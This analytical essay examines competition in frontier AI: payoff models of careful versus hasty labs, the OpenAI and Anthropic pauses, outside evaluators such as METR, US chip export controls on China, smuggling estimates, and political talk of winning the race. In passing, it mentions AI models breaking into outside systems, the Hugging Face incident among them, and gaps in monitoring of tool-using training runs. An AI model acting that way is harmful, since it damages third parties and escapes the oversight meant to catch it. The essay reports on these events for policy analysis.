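| | B careful | B hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 50, 50 | −16, 48 |
| **A hasty** | 48, −16 | −11.2, −11.2 |

Mutual care and mutual haste can each last, because neither company gains by changing course alone.

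A's best choice depends on the chance, q, that B will be careful. Care is worth 50q − 16(1 − q) to A, and haste is worth 48q − 11.2(1 − q), so care is better only if q is above about 71%. Two companies that would both prefer to be careful together could still race if each thinks there is only a 60% chance that the other will be careful.

Verification reduces how much the companies need to trust each other. Suppose A starts out careful and has a 50% chance of noticing that B is rushing in time to match it. A then loses less if it has misjudged B, and care becomes the better choice at q = 55%. With a 90% chance of noticing, q = 19% is enough. Outside evaluators have started working inside OpenAI and Anthropic and could provide this kind of warning. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors.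 METR also works inside Anthropic, so each company has some reason to believe METR's reports about the other, provided both let it publish enough.

The game is an assurance game only if a catastrophe would reduce each company's payoff by between 110 and 150. Below that range it is a prisoner's dilemma again, and above it, being careful is the better choice even if the rival rushes. An incident like the Hugging Face break-in could move a company from one range to another by persuading its managers that a catastrophe would be worse, or more likely, than they had thought. A company that slows down alone may believe that its rivals will follow, or it may fear a catastrophe enough to slow down even if they don't.

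### Did rivals slow down too?

No rival is known to have paused because OpenAI did. Axios reported in August that all the frontier companies had signed a letter supporting "pacing" AI development, but that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that he might try to arrange a voluntary pause with other companies. OpenAI then paused alone, and Anthropic's delay began about a month after OpenAI had resumed work.

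Google's four releases in seven weeks began around the time OpenAI's autumn pause ended. Google had almost certainly planned most of them already, because a company cannot build a new model in eleven days, so the timing is weak evidence that Google took advantage of the pause. There is no public evidence that a rival moved a launch forward or hired more people for capability research after hearing about a pause, either of which would be a stronger sign.

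The pauses are hardly visible in OpenAI's release schedule. The company launched GPT-6 Astra sixteen days after announcing the first pause, GPT-6.1 Terra less than four weeks after the autumn pause ended, and GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks after that. The pauses may have delayed models the public has not yet seen, especially if the largest run stayed on hold for long, but they do not seem to have given rivals much chance to gain ground in 2026.

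It is too early to say how rivals will respond to Anthropic. They learned of its delay only on 30 November, and a model that starts pretraining in January will not reach customers for months.

### Other reasons to slow down

Fear of the law could produce the same pauses without any concern for the public. By 10 August, members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill (Rep. Lieu's office, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). In November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). The suit came too late to cause OpenAI's pauses, but the company's lawyers could have anticipated it. In the game with a loss of 120, an expected legal penalty of more than 4.8 for haste makes care the better choice whatever the rival does.

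Fear of legal liability fits OpenAI's slowdown better than Anthropic's, though not perfectly. OpenAI volunteered in August that its earlier monitoring had not covered all training runs in which models used tools, which is the sort of admission a plaintiff would want. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in his second essay that a new AI law should leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quoted with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company that was slowing down mainly to avoid lawsuits would be more likely to ask for protection from them.

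Companies may also pause training because they are short of computing power and need the chips to serve customers. OpenAI was short of chips in September. Siddiqui reported that it had stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 plan because Astra was so popular. But the August pause came before Astra's launch, and a company trying to save chips would not have added monitoring that uses so many. The shortage could have made the September pause easier to accept, but that pause had a separate, clear trigger.

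Some readers suspected that Anthropic gave up nothing by delaying. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the next weeks on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that if the pause were fake, an employee would probably say so. Neither comment settles the question, but an evaluator with access to Anthropic's earlier schedule could do so by checking whether the company had ever planned a November start.

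The pause was good publicity for Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares rose on the news, at a time when people concerned about AI safety were increasingly critical of the company. The rise suggests that investors did not expect the delay to do much commercial damage, and they may also have thought it made a disaster or harsh regulation less likely. However, Anthropic had already sold $81 billion of shares in its stock market debut on 19 November, so the announcement came too late to raise their sale price.

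Finally, Anthropic may have slowed down because it could do so without falling behind. Another commenter suggested that American companies had become less worried about Chinese rivals catching up. In the Oxford model, a leader whose large lead is publicly known can take more care and still win. But Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In calendar time, six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, but a much smaller share of the 6 to 12 months he gave as the usual upper limit of the American lead over China. This explanation therefore works better for the race between countries than for the race between companies.

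### Did Anthropic's own rules require the delay?

Anthropic's framework includes a threshold for AI that fits two years of progress into one, and it applies whether the company observes such a speed-up or only expects it. On 5 November 2026, METR estimated in its assessment of Anthropic that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

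The delay began in the same month and is meant to improve security and alignment, as one would want before training a model that could speed up research further. The expected acceleration probably influenced both decisions. But in the passage announcing the delay, Amodei writes that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require a higher standard for the next generation of models, and he does not mention the threshold.

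The conditional commitments from the previous section do not clearly explain the delay either. One applies if Anthropic has a clear lead, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that the leading American companies are close together. The other two apply if competitors adopt strong or better safeguards. Anthropic could have cited OpenAI's new monitoring and isolation of its models, but Amodei presented the delay as Anthropic's own initiative.

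Anthropic's delay seems to have gone beyond what its written promises required. That makes it stronger evidence against simple free-riding than a delay required by a rule, but it gives rivals less reason to trust Anthropic, because the company can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes. OpenAI's August pause had a firmer written basis in its framework's rule on Critical models.

### Critics who think the steps are too small

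In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) tried to estimate how long Anthropic's measures would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the group's model, the six-week delay postpones these capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can still find better methods and use them when pretraining starts.

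The 14-day wait has a larger effect, provided Anthropic applies it to every new model while AI is automating research. It would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei's essay recommends a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which in the same forecasting model would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these forecasts are very uncertain, but comparing them suggests that a short wait before every new model can have a larger effect than one long delay.

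Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about how much time the world needs. He thinks it will take many years to make the risk very small, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants the US to pause AI research soon and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei also plans to block models that lack matching safeguards, but Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research, similar to the rule in Gan's model.

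Mowshowitz was also unconvinced. He considered even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he thought a race to match them would not make the world safe. He also worried that Anthropic's success encourages others to build superintelligence faster. He wrote that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts its own interests and sometimes does not, and that outsiders cannot always tell when it had no choice.

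If Lifland's estimate is roughly right, the delay is also weaker evidence of Anthropic's restraint than it appears. A free-riding company might well accept losing two or three days of progress to improve its reputation. The 14-day wait will be a better test, because Anthropic will lose time with each new model, including when a rival has just taken the lead.

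## Are chip export controls and access bans meant to keep a rival from growing stronger?

Anthropic wants the US government to slow down China as well as American companies. According to Rhodium Group's December 2026 research note *Recursive Self-Denial*, Anthropic and many American hawks argue that the United States has limited time to use its lead in computing power, and can pace its own AI development only if China slows down too. That is a preventive argument. Washington has restricted China's supply of AI chips since October 2022, but it has also decided more than once to sell China better chips, which is harder to explain as prevention.

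### How the controls work

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can supply them. Nvidia designs the most widely used ones, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and three companies make nearly all the fast memory that sits beside the processor. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and it has never shipped one to China. Chinese factories can print finer circuits with older machines, though not the finest, by exposing the same layer several times. This method is slower and spoils more chips.

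Because there are so few suppliers, a government can control most of the market with the cooperation of a handful of companies. American law also covers many chips made abroad with American technology, so the US government can restrict what TSMC makes for a Chinese customer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues the export rules and licences. It normally refuses applications that fall under a "presumption of denial", while exporters have a real chance of approval under case-by-case review.

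BIS ranks chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The weaker H20, which Nvidia designed for China, has a TPP of about 2,400, and the newer B200 about 36,000.

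| Date | Change | China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking machines | Tighter |
| October 2023 | New chip thresholds; licences for Chinese-owned companies abroad | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Controls on fast memory and more machines | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Diffusion rule, with worldwide chip licensing | Tighter on paper |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Tighter |
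| May 2025 | Decision not to enforce the diffusion rule | Looser |
| July and August 2025 | H20 licences in return for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
| September 2025 | Affiliates Rule, covering subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | Tighter until its suspension in November |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for large-scale remote access and for shipments to five more countries | Tighter |

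The first rule required a licence only for chips that both calculated fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as its best chips but exchanged data more slowly. BIS dropped the data-exchange test in October 2023. A trade-law summary, *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, described the update as closing loopholes and limiting China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall just under the new thresholds. It calculates slowly but has fast memory, which makes it good at running already-trained models.

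The diffusion rule of January 2025 went much further, requiring licences for advanced chips worldwide and putting new controls on the weights of closed AI models, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Its stated purpose, according to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries that accepted security conditions. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. *Enforcement pause has limits* (2026) describes BIS guidance confirming that the older requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad stayed in force.

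### From the H20 to the H200, and the rule of November 2026

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion. Three months later the administration reversed the decision, and in August it agreed to license the chip in return for 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 in return for a 25% cut. The H200's total processing performance is nearly seven times the H20's.

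The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the promise into a rule. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample of each batch. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received. Because those customers had been buying H200s since 2024, the cap allowed large sales from the start.

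Chinese companies had also been renting chips in other countries when they could not import them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) then restricted this practice. Suppliers now need a licence to equip any foreign data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), and data centres already doing so had 90 days to obtain one. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit also applies to the combined total of linked sites, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting one service across several buildings.

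The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H200s. DeepSeek, an efficient Chinese company, reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, with a combined TPP of about 32 million. The threshold is a little over a third of that, and far below the clusters that American companies use today.

The November rule also requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports its shipments. Chinese companies can still rent computing capacity inside the United States, according to *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026).

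As of December 2026, the resulting rules are odd. A Chinese company may buy H200s for use in China if BIS approves, and it may rent newer chips in Texas without a licence. But it needs a licence to rent those newer chips in bulk in Malaysia, and BIS will normally refuse to let it own an H200 there.

### A larger lead or a weaker army?

Three weeks before the first controls, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States used to aim to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but that in advanced chips it must now keep "as large of a lead as possible". That is a broader goal than keeping chips out of Chinese weapons.

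Sullivan's speech does not show that he expected the lead to shrink, though. In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal body, warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade, which is better evidence of that fear. Washington therefore had an official warning of decline before it acted. This meets a necessary condition for the preventive explanation but does not prove it.

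The Commerce Department gave other reasons in October 2022, saying that China used advanced computing to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and commit human-rights abuses. In April 2023 Sullivan himself said the controls were tailored measures, not a "technology blockade". The November 2026 rule again lists weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

Concern for human rights explains little about how the controls work. Face recognition runs well on chips far below the controls' thresholds, so a government worried mainly about surveillance would restrict the companies that provide it, as the United States did when it blacklisted several in 2019. A military motive is more plausible, but the controls apply to any company headquartered in China, including online retailers. Officials can defend this breadth by saying that they cannot check what a buyer does with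 a chip.

The November rule gives that defence some support. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted recommender systems, which choose products and videos for users, because they "do not pose the same national security threat". This suggests that officials do separate civilian uses from military ones when they think they can. But recommender systems also contribute little to building more capable AI, so a government trying to hold back China's AI companies would exempt them too.

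The rule's restrictions are more informative. They are meant to "undermine" Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips, whether or not a company works with the army. Morrison Foerster, a law firm with no need to defend the policy, said the long-term aim was to limit the computing power China can get for frontier models with military and civilian purposes. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, as saying the rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". The committee does not write export rules, but his statement shows what some of the rules' strongest supporters in Congress want from them.

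### Did the controls tighten as China caught up?

The 3 percent gap mentioned earlier is the narrowest estimate of the difference between the best American and Chinese models. It probably understates the difference, because two models can both do well on an old test even if one can handle much longer tasks. Estimates in months avoid some of this problem. Epoch AI, a research group, found in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Amodei's usual upper limit of 6 to 12 months is similar.

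The gap in computing power is much larger. Rhodium Group expects the United States to have six or seven times as much computing power in 2027 as Chinese companies can use, if Washington doesn't tighten its controls further. Chinese companies have come close to matching American models with far less hardware, partly through efficiency and partly, if the accusations are right, by copying.

If the controls were meant to keep a rival from growing stronger, they should have tightened as Chinese models caught up, and at first they did. Officials issued the early rules while Chinese models were well behind, but they were already worried about the future. DeepSeek's R1 appeared four months after OpenAI previewed o1, and the H20 restriction followed in April 2025.

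That pattern ended between July 2025 and January 2026, when the administration allowed exports of the H20 and then the H200 to China, although DeepSeek had just shown how close a Chinese company could get to American developers. No public estimate suggested that the American lead had become more secure. A government mainly concerned with keeping a rival from growing stronger would have been more likely to tighten the controls.

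The November 2026 rule again fits, since the gap was at a record low and AI had begun to speed up AI research. But a scandal also explains the date. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had just resigned after admitting an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). US officials suspect Megaspeed of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). The Democrats had also just won Congress, and Morrison Foerster noted predictions of intense oversight.

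The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued, according to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Rhodium Group described this as a coup by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had been pressing for months to blacklist Megaspeed. American policy came partly from a struggle between officials who wanted different things, so it may not have had a single motive.

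### What the United States gave up

A government that uses export controls to keep a rival from growing stronger should be willing to accept economic losses at home. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated in 2024 that American suppliers affected by export controls had lost about $130 billion in market value. Nvidia's write-off on its H20 chip was a further loss. These losses fell on domestic companies that had lobbied against the rules, so trade protection is a poor explanation for the controls.

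The November rule was costly too. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, cites reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks froze loans for related projects. It values the affected trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

The administration also risked what Stan described as an unwritten bargain, in which Washington holds off on new technology restrictions while China keeps critical minerals flowing. Washington issued the rule three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the chip dispute was still unresolved after the meeting and that the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If the administration had wanted the restrictions only as leverage, it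 could have threatened them before the summit and imposed them if the talks failed.

### Why sell chips to a rival?

One reason to sell chips to China is to keep it dependent on American technology. Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips write software for those chips, which leaves Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, with fewer customers. In July 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". Selling could therefore be preventive too, because it holds back China's chip industry, even though it helps China's AI companies. The January rule's cap fits this aim, since BIS wrote that the conditions should stop China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's.

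The government's 25% cut does not fit the argument that selling chips to China makes its companies dependent on American suppliers. A seller who wants dependent customers keeps prices low, but a charge this large makes Huawei's chips more attractive. (The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects the money as a tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing on their way to China.) Huang and other opponents of tighter controls have a better version of the argument, in which the United States sells freely and gains influence later, but it works only if Beijing lets Chinese companies buy the chips.

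A government trying to stop a rival from growing stronger might also relent because its restrictions have started to do it more harm, just as the declining state in the two-stage example holds back when war would be too damaging. China made the American restrictions more damaging to the United States in October 2025 by broadly limiting rare-earth exports, ten days after the Affiliates Rule appeared. After talks between Trump and Xi, China suspended its limits and the United States suspended its rule for a year, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*. American weapons and car factories need rare-earth magnets, so even a government worried about its future strength could accept this exchange.

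That explanation fits the H200 sales less well. Trump announced them more than a month after the truce, and Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chips. This suggests that China was not demanding the chips in exchange for its minerals.

Money and an interest in making deals explain the H200 decision better than prevention does. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a mainly preventive government would license such a chip 15% of the time, and one mainly interested in revenue and leverage would do so 60% of the time, the sale would lower the probability that the government was mainly preventive from 50% to 20%. This applies to the Trump administration in that period. The sale is little evidence about the motives of the Biden administration, which tightened the rules year after year and never sold an exemption.

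Letting Chinese companies rent chips in the United States is easier to reconcile with prevention, because Washington can cut off access to rented chips in a crisis but cannot cut off chips in Shanghai. But the companies would keep any models they had already trained, so renting still gives China a lasting benefit.

### How many restricted chips reach China?

In May 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of Nvidia's newest systems weighs nearly two tonnes. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) reported that on 3 December 2026 Huang, by then back in charge of Nvidia, told a Senate committee he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips to China. His admission is good evidence of smuggling because it embarrasses his company and makes tougher rules more likely.

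The number of restricted chips that have reached China is much less certain. Nanos and colleagues estimated that China had obtained more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is between 750,000 and a million chips. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security had earlier estimated that around 140,000 were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

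SemiAnalysis sells the private data behind its estimate, so outsiders can check only the part that rests on trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times more server value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending. Much of that gap has an innocent cause. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it went first, so a server that travels through Malaysia counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures but as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. The category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China.

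Prices are more convincing. Nanos and colleagues found that servers coming from Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, far too high for ordinary machines. The average jumped in 2026, but the United States began licensing the H200 that year, and a server with eight of those chips costs roughly the same as these servers, so some of the trade may have been legal.

Weak enforcement of the controls is evidence about their motive. Rhodium Group cited reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on 23 November, only after the scandal broke. A government determined to stop China's rise probably would not have paused its inquiry after hearing from the company selling the chips.

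### Have the controls worked?

The controls have hurt Chinese AI companies. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Some companies want the hardware enough to pay smugglers or rent servers abroad. But nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been without the controls, and a gap of several months is consistent with a large effect or a small one. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concluded that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership.

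Rhodium Group estimated how two policies would affect computing power. Under the transactional policy, Chinese companies rent computing power through large American cloud providers. Under the strict policy, the US government stops smuggling, controls remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. The table gives American computing power in 2030 as a multiple of what Chinese companies can use.

| US policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
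|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls help the United States in both columns, and by much more if Chinese factories struggle. But strict controls may push those factories to improve. If China's production would grow slowly under the transactional policy but quickly under the strict one, the ratio is 5 either way, and the United States has given up the revenue without improving the ratio. That is the worst case for supporters of controls, but it is not clearly the most likely, because China was spending heavily on its own chip industry long before October 2022. Even then, strict controls would double the gap in 2027, from 6 times to 12, which could matter a great deal if the next two years are decisive.

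### How China has answered

China has used its control of minerals in much the same way. In 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need. In December 2024 it banned exports of both metals and of antimony to the United States, one day after Washington restricted exports of fast memory chips. It suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of the trade truce.

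China strongly criticized the November 2026 rule, but its response was mild. The foreign ministry accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries, as Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later, Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) announced that the mineral ban would stay suspended until 27 January 2027. That date is just after the truce expires, so China can restore the ban within weeks if the talks go badly. China never suspended a separate ban on exports to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control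 on strategic metals* (2026).

China's limits on buying American chips are more surprising. In 2025 officials discouraged companies from ordering the H20 and questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors. In January 2026 they reportedly told companies to buy the H200 only when necessary. Beijing is accepting slower progress now so that Washington cannot cut off Chinese companies later. This is the reverse of Lutnick's plan and suggests that Chinese leaders take the danger of dependence seriously.

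Denying a rival technology can also give it a reason to act. In the two-stage example, the rival has a 0.4 chance of winning today. If that chance would stay the same, peace is worth up to 1 + 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 4 to the rival and fighting is worth 0.4 × 11 − 1 = 3.4, so it keeps the peace. If new controls would cut its future chance to 0.1, peace is worth at most 1, but fighting today is still worth 3.4. The rising state is now a declining one and has the same motive to strike early that the other side had. Fighting here can mean any use of power that also hurts the side using it, such as cutting off minerals while the other side still depends on them.

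The usual historical example is Japan, whose navy had about two years of fuel when the United States cut off its oil in 1941 and pressed for war before it ran out. China's position is less desperate, because its existing chips keep working and its factories are improving. If its leaders expect to catch up in chipmaking, they have reason to wait. The danger would be greater if they came to believe that an American lead in self-improving AI would soon be permanent.

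### Company bans and copying disputes

Companies restrict their rivals too. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its services to any company more than 50% owned by Chinese firms, wherever that company operates. Anthropic later said cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue, when its annualized revenue was around $5 billion.

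Anthropic said it imposed the ban because Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and because they could use Claude to advance their own AI and compete with American companies. The second reason is explicitly about a rival's future strength. But the ban also covers a Chinese-owned games company that will never build a frontier model, so it is broader than prevention requires.

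Anthropic has treated an American competitor similarly. In August 2025 it cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI had broken its terms, and it bars all customers from using Claude to build competing models. OpenAI was already an established competitor, and Anthropic could hardly have hoped to stop its rise. Such restrictions are common in business, since companies rarely want to supply a product that helps a rival make its own.

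Copying disputes are about distillation, training one model on another's answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of those exchanges, so copying from Claude can't explain much of its progress. These figures come from Anthropic, the accuser. American companies have also trained models on other people's writing without asking.

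Blocking distillation protects a company's current product and also slows its rivals' future progress, so it is weak evidence of a preventive motive rather than ordinary competition. Any company would try to stop others from copying its service, even if it had no fear of being overtaken.

Lobbying for chip controls asks the government to weaken a competitor, which goes beyond protecting a product. In January 2025 Amodei argued that controls could decide whether China would match the United States in powerful AI, and that even a temporary American lead might become lasting. This is close to a standard argument for preventive action. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls, since chips that don't go to China are available to American buyers. Nvidia has the opposite interest, and its executives have argued the opposite just as confidently.

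Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars, which is some evidence that it believes what it says about China, although the ban may also have earned it goodwill in Washington. A better test is whether Anthropic becomes more willing to slow down if controls widen the American lead, since its argument for pacing is that the lead makes slowing down possible. A company that lobbied for controls simply to beat its competitors would go just as fast with a longer lead.

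## Has talk of winning the race led governments to relax safety rules?

President Trump sees the American lead as a reason not to slow down. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei urged the whole industry to go slower, reporters asked Trump whether it should. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He also suggested that winning would help deal with the risks.

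A government that believes this will see every safety rule as a possible loss of national power. If it free-rides on safety, it would be expected to loosen its rules as China catches up and offer to keep them if China keeps its own.

### What American leaders have said

The boldest proposal came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. It recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at all mental work. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can shift the balance of power, and that China was racing towards AGI. But Helberg also advised Palantir, a defence software company, and the commission wanted the programme to include multiyear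 contracts and funding for AI, cloud and data-centre companies.

Congress has not created such a programme. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to speed up scientific research with the government's data and supercomputers.

Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). He promised to stop authoritarian regimes from stealing American AI and chips, according to The American Bazaar. Associated Press (2025) described the speech as a rebuke to Europe, whose "excessive regulation" he thought could cripple the industry. Vance also said his position did not mean that all safety concerns "go out the window". *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quoted that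 line with approval.

The administration's action plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, treated global dominance in AI as a matter of national security. It directed agencies to find and remove rules that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI rules when deciding whether to give it money. But it also proposed more safety work in some areas, calling for government tests of frontier models, research into how models work, and screening of customers who order synthetic DNA.

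By the autumn of 2026, AI models had broken into outside systems, and even the race's supporters were talking about safety. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails" but said that losing the American edge over China would threaten national security. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance still preferred to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

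### What Chinese plans and proposals say

The *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, issued by China's State Council in 2017, described AI as a new focus of international competition and aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also promised laws, ethical norms and ways to assess safety by 2025.

At a Politburo study session in April 2025, President Xi Jinping again combined the two themes. According to Xinhua, he called for self-reliance in chips and software, and for systems to give early warning of AI risks and respond to emergencies. In August the State Council published its "AI Plus" policy, which aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. These are targets for using AI throughout the economy, and neither the policy nor Xinhua's account sets a date for AGI.

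Chinese diplomats present their country as a supporter of common rules. In the *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023, China called for AI to remain under human control and opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' progress. In July 2025, three days after the American action plan came out, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

These proposals would also help China catch up, since a country that is behind gains from rules that restrain the leader, and even more from rules against export controls. They are therefore weak evidence that China would accept limits on its own best models. China's public plans are also weak evidence that it is not racing to AGI, since DeepSeek has made AGI its goal and the government doesn't need to announce a target.

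### What is the talk evidence of?

A leader may talk of winning because he fears a power shift, because he wants support for data centres and subsidies, or because the phrase is popular and easy to say. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90 percent of leaders who fear a power shift would talk this way, along with 90 percent of those promoting an industrial policy and 70 percent of those seeking popularity. If the real numbers are similar, we cannot tell from the talk whether a leader is motivated by fear or industrial policy, and he is only about 1.3 times as likely to talk this way for either of those reasons as he is when seeking popularity.

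Leaders' unpopular decisions are better evidence of their motives than their talk. Superville and Tang reported that Trump kept supporting data centres in an election year while candidates from both parties distanced themselves from the projects. He is unlikely to have done so to win popularity. His support could reflect either a desire for investment or fear of China, and his administration's chip sales to China fit the desire for investment better.

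Trump also says that the United States is leading everybody in the race, which fits poorly with fear of decline. A leader who expects to stay ahead has little reason for preventive action, though he may still worry that regulation would end his country's lead.

### Which rules has Washington dropped?

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported. Party politics explains the revocation better than China's progress does. The Republican Party had promised it six months earlier, complaining that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. The revocation also cannot have been a response to R1, the model that convinced many Americans that China was close behind,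 because DeepSeek released it the same day.

The attempts to override state AI laws have a similar weakness as evidence of free-riding. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Supporters argued that companies could not beat China while obeying fifty sets of rules. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatening to withhold some of their broadband money.

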